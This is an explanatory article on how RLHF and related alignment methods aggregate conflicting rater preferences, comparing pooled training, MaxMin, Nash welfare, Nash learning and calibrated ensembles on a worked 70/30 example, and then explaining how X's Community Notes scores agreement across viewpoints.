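Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that training can produce a policy that reflects almost none of a minority's preferences, even when the reward model represents the raters' choices perfectly. They call this preference collapse. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers and training has no penalty for diverging from the reference model, the policy that maximises reward gives that answer every time.

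With the usual penalty, the policy that maximises the training objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the score of answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, this means

policy odds = reference odds × (rater odds)^(1/β)

A 70% majority has odds of 7 to 3. If β is 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives about 4,800 to 1. The table assumes a reference model that favours neither answer.

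| Raters who prefer the answer | Policy gives it when β = 1 | Policy gives it when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |

A small β matters most when one group is clearly but not overwhelmingly larger. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' proportions only if the reference model is neutral, and no real language model is. If the reference model gives the majority's answer 10% of the time and 70% of raters prefer that answer, the policy trained at β = 1 gives it only about 21% of the time.

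Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Meta's Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or parts of words, which makes long answers much less likely than short ones. A model's strong preference for one answer can therefore come from its pretraining and have little to do with what most raters wanted.

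The formula also describes the end point of training, but developers often stop earlier, which reduces the bias without removing it. A real reward model may also misestimate the size of the raters' majority, in which case the choice of β can partly correct the error. Xiao and colleagues say that the effect of β may then be fairly small, so a β of 0.1 does not necessarily mean a tenfold exaggeration in every model.

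Collapse is not automatic in theory either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that chooses between answers with the probabilities fitted to the pooled data, without further training to maximise the score. It proves that such a model has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. On a question that splits raters 70 to 30, the minority would get its way about 30% of the time. The result assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the training questions resemble those in use.

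However, proportional answers are not necessarily good. A member of group N who asks for help and gets A benefits little from someone else getting C.

### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training at least makes people better off on average. They define the distortion of a method as

distortion = best achievable average value / average value of the trained policy

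in the worst case over all possible populations. In the 70/30 example the ratio is 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14, which is a fairly mild loss. Other populations do far worse. Suppose 51% of people value answer A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins the vote, with an average value of about 0.005, although B would have provided 0.49. That is a ratio of 96, and making the majority's preference even weaker raises it without limit.

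Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds by assuming that raters are less certain when two answers are close in value. Each rater picks x over y with probability

sigmoid(k · (u(x) − u(y)))

where u is the answer's value to that rater, between 0 and 1, and k measures how precisely choices follow values. (They write k as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) At k = 5, a rater picks an ideal answer over a useless one 99% of the time, but picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.8 only 73% of the time.

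This hesitation restores some of the missing information. In the 70/30 example with k = 5, M's raters often choose B over A because they like both, while N's raters almost never choose A. A's lead over B shrinks to 52–48, B beats C 77–23, and B now has the highest Borda count. With β at 0.1, the trained policy would give B about 63% of the time. At k = 10, the raters hesitate less and A regains first place. A little inconsistency among raters can therefore help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) pursues a related idea by modelling how long raters take to choose as well as what they choose.

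The noise cannot restore everything. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority loves one answer and finds the others useless, while the majority mildly prefers any of the others. They set the sizes of the two groups so that every comparison comes out at 50–50. The data then look like coin flips, and no method can find the answer that would do the most good. If each rater gives one comparison, this puts a floor under the distortion of every method:

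D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5 the floor is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no permitted rival beats head-to-head, reaches this floor exactly. RLHF does worse. Gölz and colleagues showed that without a limit on distance from the reference model, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most D(k) squared. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) have since tightened the upper bound for the Borda rule to twice D(k).

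| Method and setting | Worst-case distortion with unlimited comparisons | At k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least D(k) | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | D(k) | 2.5 |
| Borda rule, to which RLHF corresponds when it has no limit on leaving the reference model | At most 2D(k) | At most 5.1 |
| RLHF that must stay close to the reference model | Can grow exponentially with k | No general upper bound given |

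The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can realistically write. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of the two remaining answers wrong. The policy has to choose between those two and picks the one that only a tiny minority values. If the pairs are also sampled in a correlated way, the distortion has no bound. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

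A model can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In the original 70/30 example, Nash learning with no limit on how far it moves from the reference model would always choose A, because A beats both rivals, and group N would get nothing. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it.

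These are worst cases, and data from real people look less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators in Meta's Community Alignment dataset and calculated how each would fare under pooled RLHF. Some would fare worse than if the model chose between answers at random. But the most damaging pattern, a small group with very strong preferences facing a large majority with weak opposite ones, did not generally appear in that dataset or in three others, on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. For kidneys and food, people mostly differed in how strongly they felt, while for chatbot answers and trolley problems they disagreed about which option was better. The estimates describe each chatbot answer with only 15 features, so they may miss some preferences.

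### Whether the majority should prevail

One could object that the model in the example did what it should, since most people preferred A, the panel was representative, and the side with more votes usually wins in a democracy.

Favouring the majority is clearly right for some questions. When raters judge a matter of fact, their votes are evidence, and more votes make the evidence stronger. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model should not give the wrong drug dosage in a share of its answers because a minority of raters insists on it.

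Majority rule is also reasonable when the stakes are modest and different people lose each time. Coyne notes that it is the default way to settle disagreements and can give losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when there are many votes on different issues. Suppose majority vote decides ten questions about a model's style, and 30% of people are in the minority on each. If being in the minority on one question is unrelated to being in the minority on the others, each person wins about seven times out of ten on average, and only about six people in a million lose every time. Counting votes also avoids having to measure how strongly people feel, which is difficult. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and people would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that strong feelings counted for more.

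The case for following the majority is much weaker when the majority gains little and the minority loses a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their feedback trains the model to mention the grants less. If 80 students each gain 0.05 from a slightly shorter answer and 20 each lose 0.8 because they never learn of the money, the total gain is 4 and the total loss is 16. In the original example, richer families are overrepresented among the users, but a representative panel would produce the same result wherever low-income students are a minority.

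The argument about taking turns also fails if the same people lose every time. If the same 30% of people are in the minority on all ten questions of style, they lose all ten. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained on pooled data will suit users with several unusual tastes badly in formality, level of detail and communication style all at once. Each mismatch may be minor, but these users never benefit from taking turns.

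In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality. Everyone may have one vote, but members of a persistent minority have less power because there are fewer of them. On this view, equal weights in the training data are not enough to give raters an equal say. Coyne adds that developers who want to represent the public can still neglect minorities by removing raters with unusual judgements when selecting the pool, or by averaging out disagreement as noise when combining ratings.

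This does not mean that a minority should always get what it wants. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, distinguishes limits that protect individual rights from limits that protect the interests of powerful minorities, such as militaries or monarchies. The same distinction applies to raters. Low-income students have a strong claim to information they need, but being outnumbered does not give a similar claim to a company that dislikes an accurate answer about its products. Average value does not settle every case either. If group M made up 85% of the population instead of 70%, A would have a higher average value than B, but group N would still get nothing from A.

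A country needs a single speed limit, so somebody has to lose the vote, but a chatbot can often give different people different answers. If it gave A to group M and C to group N, everyone would receive an answer worth 1, which is better than B for both groups. Brodkey and colleagues use a similar example to show that a policy that knows which group a user belongs to can beat every policy that treats all users alike. This works only if the model can tell the groups apart and the answer is private, unlike a note under a public post, which has to be the same for all readers.

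## Rules that protect smaller groups or reward shared approval

In the 70/30 example, pooled training gives answer A almost every time, although both groups value B at 0.8. The pooled comparisons do not show that the same 30% of raters lose on every pair. Most alternatives keep some of that information by recording either which group made each comparison or how raters split on each pair, and then apply a different rule for turning conflicting preferences into a model.

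### Maximising the score of the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model r_u to each group u, then look for the policy whose lowest group score is as high as possible:

maximise over π: min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's score. In the 70/30 example, A scores 0 for group N, C scores 0 for group M, and B scores 0.8 for both, so the rule picks B.

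The case for the method starts from what the researchers call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the amount by which a policy trained for that group alone would serve it better than the pooled policy does. They prove that the gap is at least

constant · ε · (1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The guaranteed shortfall therefore grows as a group gets smaller or more unusual. This is a weaker argument for MaxMin than it seems, because any single policy leaves a gap when groups want different things. B itself gives each group 0.8 where a policy of its own would give it 1. MaxMin spreads the shortfall more evenly but cannot remove it.

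Datasets often don't record which group a rater belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer it by starting with a fixed number of reward models, assigning each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, refitting each model on its own raters, and repeating. This requires more than one comparison from each rater. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with only one, indifference looks the same as an even split between two groups with strong opposing preferences, but two can be enough under mild assumptions.

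In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. A review can be both positive and short, so the test provides little evidence about how MaxMin handles preferences that conflict.

A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, worse than guessing. MaxMin policies were then compared with policies trained on the pooled ten-to-one data. Across three datasets, their win rate against the base model, judged by the minority's standards, was 10 to 15 percentage points higher, without any loss for the majority. However, pooled training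 on equal numbers of raters from each group achieved about half to four-fifths of that gain, and the evaluation used only 50 prompts.

MaxMin compares scores between groups, so its choice also depends on where each group's zero is set. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 from all of group N's scores in the example. N's predicted choices don't change, but N now scores −0.2 under B and 0 under C. M also scores 0 under C, so the lowest score is now higher under C than under B, and the rule switches to C, which 70% of people find useless. The developer therefore has to choose a zero for each group, and the comparison data don't determine it.

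### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group-robust preference optimisation, from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applies a similar idea without a separate reward model:

minimise over π: max_g L_g(π)

L_g is the average training loss on group g's comparisons. It is low when training has made the answers that the group chose more likely relative to those it rejected. The algorithm gives every group a weight and increases the weights of groups with high losses. In simulations, this worked better than weighting groups by the inverse of their size. Inverse-size weighting compensates for a shortage of data but not for preferences that are harder to learn.

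The method needs group labels and normally puts them in the prompt. In the 70/30 example, the model can then learn to give A to group M and C to group N. If the prompt doesn't reveal the group, the best policy is the reference model, which gives each answer a third of the time. This is because the two groups rank the answers in opposite orders, so any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. The method doesn't favor B because the loss doesn't measure how strongly raters feel.

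Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's small Gemma-2B model. It reduced the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. But for each question, the training data treated the most popular option in a country as the winner, so a Japanese respondent who chose another option had no influence on Japan's signal. The method therefore helped protect countries from being outweighed by other countries, but it did not stop majorities from capturing the signal within each country.

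### Multiplying group utilities

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, scores an outcome by the geometric mean of what the groups get:

NSW = (u_1 · u_2 · … · u_n)^(1/n)

If one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, the averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so the first has higher Nash welfare. In the 70/30 example, A and C both have a product of 0 and B has a product of 0.64, so B has the highest Nash welfare.

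*Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) lists scale invariance among the properties of Nash welfare. Doubling all of one group's scores doubles every product, so the choice stays the same, whereas doubling N's scores would make MaxMin give A about 44% of the time. The product still needs a zero point for each group.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, developed the theory of learning such a policy from limited data. They fit one reward per party and maximise the average, the product or the minimum of those rewards. To allow for estimation errors, they score each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. Their guarantees assume that the developer knows each rater's party and that raters answer honestly.

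Weighted Nash welfare raises each group's value to the power of its population share, so that people count equally instead of groups. Here the product becomes u_M^0.7 · u_N^0.3, and B still scores highest. If M made up 90% of the population, the best policy would give A and B half the time each, so M would get 0.9 on average and N would get 0.4. Maximising the average would then give A every time, while MaxMin would still give B every time. Weighted Nash welfare is therefore a compromise between the two, and it reduces a group's influence gradually as the group shrinks.

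### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning has little in common with Nash welfare apart from the name. It uses Nash's idea of an equilibrium in a game between two policies:

maximise over π: min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The method needs only pairwise comparisons, not group labels or a single score for each answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which introduced the method, trains the policy against a blend of its current and initial versions and tests it on text summarisation.

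Without a penalty, Nash learning always gives A in the 70/30 example, and would do the same with a 51/49 split. It can treat the minority worse than pooled RLHF does. In the earlier case of hesitant raters (k = 5), the pooled reward model ranks B first, but Nash learning picks A because A narrowly beats B.

Nash learning does handle cyclic preferences and duplicate answers well. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No ranking can satisfy all three majorities, so Nash learning chooses each answer a third of the time. Exact duplicates don't affect it. In the earlier example, where a slightly worse copy of B made the pooled reward model switch from A to B, Nash learning would stay with A because A beats both versions 60–40.

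Voting theorists call the underlying rule maximal lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that it is the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions, one about merging electorates and one about groups of similar options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends it for language models partly because developers already collect the comparisons it needs. These are good reasons to prefer it to other ways of following the majority, but they don't address persistent minorities.

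### Ensembles that mirror the population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer one answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. They measure the error as

E[(share of functions preferring y₁ − share of raters preferring y₁)²]

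In the 70/30 example, one function ranking A-B-C with weight 0.7 and another ranking C-B-A with weight 0.3 together fit perfectly. The developer trains a policy on each function. The system can then sample a policy at random for each request according to these weights, which gives A 70% of the time and C 30%, but never B. Letting users choose a policy gives each group its favourite. The system can also show several answers together or condense them into one consensus statement.

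The method needs several raters for each pair but no record of who they are. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mix of preferences cannot be recovered from such data. For example, the same percentages also fit an ensemble that ranks A-B-C with weight 0.4, A-C-B with weight 0.3 and B-C-A with weight 0.3, which gives B 30% of the time and never gives C. A calibrated ensemble may therefore contain viewpoints that nobody holds and omit some that people do hold.

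They built ensembles of eight reward models from Llama 3 8B for four datasets. Two to four models were often enough to match the raters' percentages better than any single model that always picks the majority's preferred answer, and the gains levelled off at about six. That benchmark is rather easy to beat because it treats a single model as completely certain about every pair. A single Bradley-Terry model can express a 70% preference if its scores are read as probabilities. The stronger evidence for the method is that the models within each ensemble ranked new answers differently, whereas a single score gives only one ranking.

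The table shows the expected value to a member of each group under each rule. Only the first row includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Rule | What the model gives | Group M | Group N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF, β = 0.1 | A, almost always | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| MaxMin | B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Nash welfare | B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Worst-group loss, group unknown | Each answer a third of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
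| Worst-group loss, group in the prompt | A to M, C to N | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Nash learning | A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Calibrated two-function ensemble, sampled at random | A 70%, C 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

### Judging rules by axioms

Besides working through examples, developers can choose a rule by stating conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, called axioms, and checking which rules meet them. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, has used this approach since the 1950s. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

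Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward fitting against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, provided the reward model can produce that ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting can violate both conditions when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer.

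A model fitted to raters' preferences can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with an example of a single rater who cares mostly about accuracy and a little about detail. Answer A is far more detailed than the others, and answer B is slightly more accurate but slightly less detailed than answer C. If something limits the total weight on the two features, the fit puts nearly all of it on detail, because the answers differ most in detail. The model then scores B below C, although the rater prefers B. When there are many raters, their disagreements limit the weights, because large weights increase the loss whenever somebody disagrees.

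Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. They show that linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair, but majority consistency can fail even then. These results show that failures are possible but don't measure how often they occur. Unanimous preferences are also rare in a large pool of raters, so Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

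Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. It uses each answer's Copeland score, the number of rivals the answer beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. It needs only the majority preference for each pair and the unanimous preferences. However, it assumes that a linear reward can represent each rater's own ranking.

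Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a correction to each answer's score and find the smallest total correction that makes the conditions hold. The corrections exist only for answers already in the data, so a developer can score new answers only with the linear part. On a dataset of real preferences about deliberation, a version that also penalises errors in the linear part produced 16.12% fewer violations of the conditions than standard fitting.

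None of this helps group N. In the 70/30 example, the ranking A-B-C agrees with the majority on every pair, so pairwise majority consistency requires A to come first. MaxMin and Nash welfare violate that condition by picking B. A developer who wants B has to reject the condition, and whether that is acceptable depends on the arguments for and against majority rule.

### When a tiny group gets a veto

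MaxMin picks B whether group N makes up 30% of the population or 0.3%. That protects a small group with a reasonable complaint, but it gives the same power to a small group that is almost impossible to please.

Suppose 1% of raters form a third group that values A and C at 0 and B at 0.1, and a fourth answer, D, is worth 0.2 to everybody. MaxMin now picks D, which lowers the value for 99% of raters from 0.8 to 0.2 to raise it for the other 1% from 0.1 to 0.2. Nash welfare still picks B, because the large proportional loss for the 99% outweighs the third group's doubling. But if the third group valued B at 0, the product for B would also be 0, and Nash welfare would pick D too if it had to pick a single answer. Letting the model vary its answers removes most of this problem, because maximizing Nash welfare with each person counted equally would then give D only about 1.3% of the time.

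A group that knows the rule also has a reason to exaggerate its dissatisfaction. According to Zhong and colleagues, later research found that methods like theirs do not always reward honest ratings.

One remedy is to mix the worst-off group's score with the average, which Ramesh and colleagues suggest because pure worst-case training can be too conservative. The weighting determines how much a small group can lower everyone else's scores. Another remedy is to exclude extreme views before applying the rule, but an ordinary minority can look extreme. Halpern and colleagues define outliers in their ensembles by how often a reward function disagrees with a random rater. In the 70/30 example, group M's function disagrees 30% of the time and group N's 70%. At the strictest setting their theorem covers, the cut-off for a perfectly calibrated ensemble is twice the lowest achievable rate, or 60%,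 so group N's entire viewpoint would count as an outlier. However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee of calibration at that setting. Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to report who sets such boundaries and whether the boundaries suppress some populations more than others.

### Drawing and measuring the groups

All rules that protect groups depend on which groups the developer recognises. MaxMin protects a minority only if the groups separate raters who disagree. Suppose the developer divides raters in the 70/30 example by age, and each age band contains the same mix of M and N. Every band's reward model would then rank A first, and MaxMin would return the same answer as pooled training.

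A faction can also gain weight by splitting into several groups. If Nash welfare has one factor per group, a faction that counts as three groups gets three factors. MaxMin doesn't reward splitting in this way, but a fringe gains a potential veto once the developer recognises it as a separate group.

Many people also belong to several groups at once. A retired Catholic nurse could count as old, religious or medically trained, and her views on assisted dying may not match those of any of the three groups. Treating every combination of categories as a separate group leaves too few people in each. Four attributes with five values each produce 625 combinations, so a pool of 3,000 people would average fewer than five per combination. The clustering in MaxMin-RLHF avoids demographic labels but still assigns each rater to a single group across all topics. Halpern and colleagues built their ensembles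 without groups, partly because people's preferences change with context and people who match on all recorded traits can still disagree sharply.

A reward model's accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. If the model predicts 70% of a group's choices correctly, an estimate from 25 comparisons has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 2,500 comparisons. Among 20 groups with this same accuracy and 25 comparisons each, the lowest estimate will typically be about 53%. A rule that focuses on the worst group would then focus on one that the model serves as well as the others. The algorithm that Ramesh and colleagues use weights each sampled comparison in inverse proportion to the size of its group. This corrects for how rarely small groups are sampled, but it also makes one careless click from a group with 1% of the data count a hundred times as much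 as it would without the correction.

Collecting more data from poorly measured groups is a more direct solution. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a way to allocate a limited budget for human feedback according to how much each group's signal would improve.

Other recent methods aim to equalise outcomes directly. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains the reward model under fairness constraints based on how well it matches the preferences of different demographic groups. This makes sense when the model predicts one group's preferences badly for lack of data. It can't settle a real conflict with a single score, because M and N disagree about every pair, so a model that predicts one group's preferences correctly gets the other's wrong. *APPA* (2026) adapts group weights during training and reports both the average and the lowest group score. But each group's score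 is an average over all test questions, so a model could serve a group badly on religion and still get a good lowest score if it did well on everything else.

The evidence for all these rules comes mostly from small models, simulated raters or narrow datasets. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging serves minority groups worse, but it used controlled data and fixed clusters and did not test production datasets. It is still unclear how well the rules would work in a large commercial model with thousands of real raters.

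### One answer or several

Giving each group its own answer looks like the obvious solution in the table because everyone gets 1. It also avoids the veto problem, since one group's preferences need not affect another group's answer. Personalised models go further and estimate a separate reward for each user. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, they can do this from a handful of choices by assuming that everyone's preferences combine a few shared components. *MPO* (2025) proposes training policies separately and then mixing them, which makes it easier to serve several preferences without training a new model for each combination.

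This approach works best for matters of taste or personal circumstances. A beginner and a specialist can get different explanations of the same disease, and neither is harmed by what the other reads.

The case for giving everyone the same answer is stronger when people need common ground. If two neighbours ask about a local tax proposal and get answers tailored to their existing views, they may end up further apart. Surveys and proposals for personalised models both warn of such echo chambers. With a single answer, the system also doesn't have to guess a user's politics or religion, and critics can inspect that answer more easily than thousands of private variants.

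Random sampling from an ensemble may be useful for story ideas, but on a contested subject such as abortion, a user would get one side's answer by chance, with no sign that another user got the opposite. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be safer on such subjects, although an apparently neutral answer can also favour one side through its framing.

When one text has to serve everybody, the rules that select B require data on which raters tend to disagree with each other. Volunteers on a public platform rarely state their group, and some would lie about it if that gave them more influence. Community Notes therefore infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings.

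## How Community Notes scores agreement across viewpoints

Raters rate a proposed Community Note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can add tags such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". The scoring software converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0.

### The model behind the score

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method while working at Twitter, where Birdwatch was the programme's original name. They had very little data on each note. In the first 45 weeks, 7,544 raters judged notes from a pool of 15,368, but the median note had only four ratings. A table with a row for every rater and a column for every note would be almost entirely empty. Their method, matrix factorisation, gives each rater and each note two numbers, which together predict the ratings that do exist:

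r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here r̂_un is the predicted rating of note n by rater u. The terms on the right are:

- μ, the global intercept, which captures how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u, the rater intercept, which captures how lenient rater u is
- i_n, the note intercept, which captures how helpful raters find note n once the other terms have explained what they can
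- f_u, the rater factor, which places rater u on the main line of disagreement
- f_n, the note factor, which shows which side the note appeals to and how strongly

The product f_u · f_n raises the predicted rating when f_u and f_n have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The factors come from the ratings alone. If two raters usually agree with each other and disagree with a third, the best fit tends to put the pair on one side of zero and the third rater on the other. The choice of positive side is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every factor leaves the predictions unchanged. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the rater factor on X closely matches political ideology, with left-leaning rating patterns below zero and right-leaning ones above.

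Recommender systems use the same kind of model to predict what a particular customer will like, so they need the product of the two factors. Community Notes instead estimates how much of a note's approval comes from matching viewpoints, excludes that part, and uses the note's intercept, i_n, as its bridging score.

### Why viewpoint gets the credit first

The software chooses all these numbers together by solving

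minimise Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i · (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + λ_f · (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The first sum is the squared error over all recorded ratings. The other two parts are penalties that pull the numbers towards zero, which limits how much a few ratings can sway the model. This is called regularisation. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, so the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size. The fit therefore favours factors over intercepts wherever viewpoint can explain a rating.

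Suppose μ is 0.17 and a note has ratings only from people with a rater factor of +1 and a rater intercept of 0, all of whom mark it Helpful. The model has to explain the remaining 0.83 of each rating. A high i_n, meaning the note is good, would fit the ratings as well as a high f_n, meaning it appeals to that side. The penalties make f_n five times as large as i_n, so f_n is about 0.69 and i_n only about 0.14. With equal penalties, each would be about 0.41, and an intercept of 0.40 is enough for public display. A note can therefore get a high score only if viewpoint explains its approval poorly, which requires Helpful ratings from people with different factors.

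Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties deliberately. They considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one.

### A worked example

To see what the intercept measures, ignore the penalties for a moment and keep μ at 0.17. All rater intercepts are 0, and every rater has a factor of +1 or −1. If the +1 side rates a note 1 and the −1 side rates it 0, the model has to satisfy two equations:

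0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.33 and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.5, so the note stays hidden. Neither equation includes the number of raters on each side, so the intercept is still 0.33 if 70% of the raters come from the friendly side and the mean rating is 0.70. A note that both sides rate 0.8 on average has an intercept of 0.63 and a factor of 0, so it qualifies for display.

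| Average rating from +1 side | Average rating from −1 side | Raters from +1 side | Mean rating | Note intercept | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.33 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.43 | Yes |

Birdwatch's earlier rule recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were Helpful. The note in the third row would have passed because nine in ten of its raters came from the side that liked it. Real pools can be lopsided too, though less so. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 58.4% of raters belonged to the larger camp between June and September 2022. Restoring the penalties changes little in the 70% case, where the intercept falls from 0.33 to about 0.325 with ten ratings.

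The last row shows that the score does not require equal approval. In this simplified setting, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.17. A note that one side loves and the other mostly rejects can therefore score the same as a note that both sides rate 0.6. The MaxMin rule, which uses only the worse-off group's rating, would score the first note much lower. Community Notes protects a smaller side from being outnumbered, but strong approval on one side can still make up for weak approval on the other.

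### From the score to public display

A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 qualifies for Helpful status, which it needs to appear under the post for all users. Wojcik and colleagues labelled notes Not Helpful at −0.08 or lower, while Alimohammadi and colleagues give the cut-off as below −0.05. Notes between the two thresholds keep the label Needs More Ratings and stay hidden from the public.

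Before applying the thresholds, the original system dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It then ran the model twice, leaving out raters with poor records the second time.

X has since added many conditions, so an intercept above 0.40 is no longer sufficient by itself. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists a limit on polarisation (the note factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5), minimum levels of net helpful ratings, and filters based on the tags. The software also runs separate models for particular topics and groups of users.

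According to documentation that X updated in March 2025, every note waits at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings. A second model then predicts whether the note would soon lose Helpful status if it went public, using signals such as how widely the approving raters' viewpoints vary and whether the ratings arrived in bursts. If it predicts a loss, the note can wait up to another 180 minutes. This model can only delay a note, since matrix factorisation still determines the final status. X allows the delay to affect up to 60% of the notes that eventually settle as Helpful.

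Only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible on X, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. X publishes the algorithm and the data, so outsiders can check how the system reaches its decisions.

### The original Birdwatch evaluation

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes chosen this way helped people who had not rated them. They surveyed Twitter users outside the programme and showed them posts that volunteers had annotated. They randomly assigned users to three groups: one saw only the post, a second also saw the note, and a third saw both and said whether the note was helpful.

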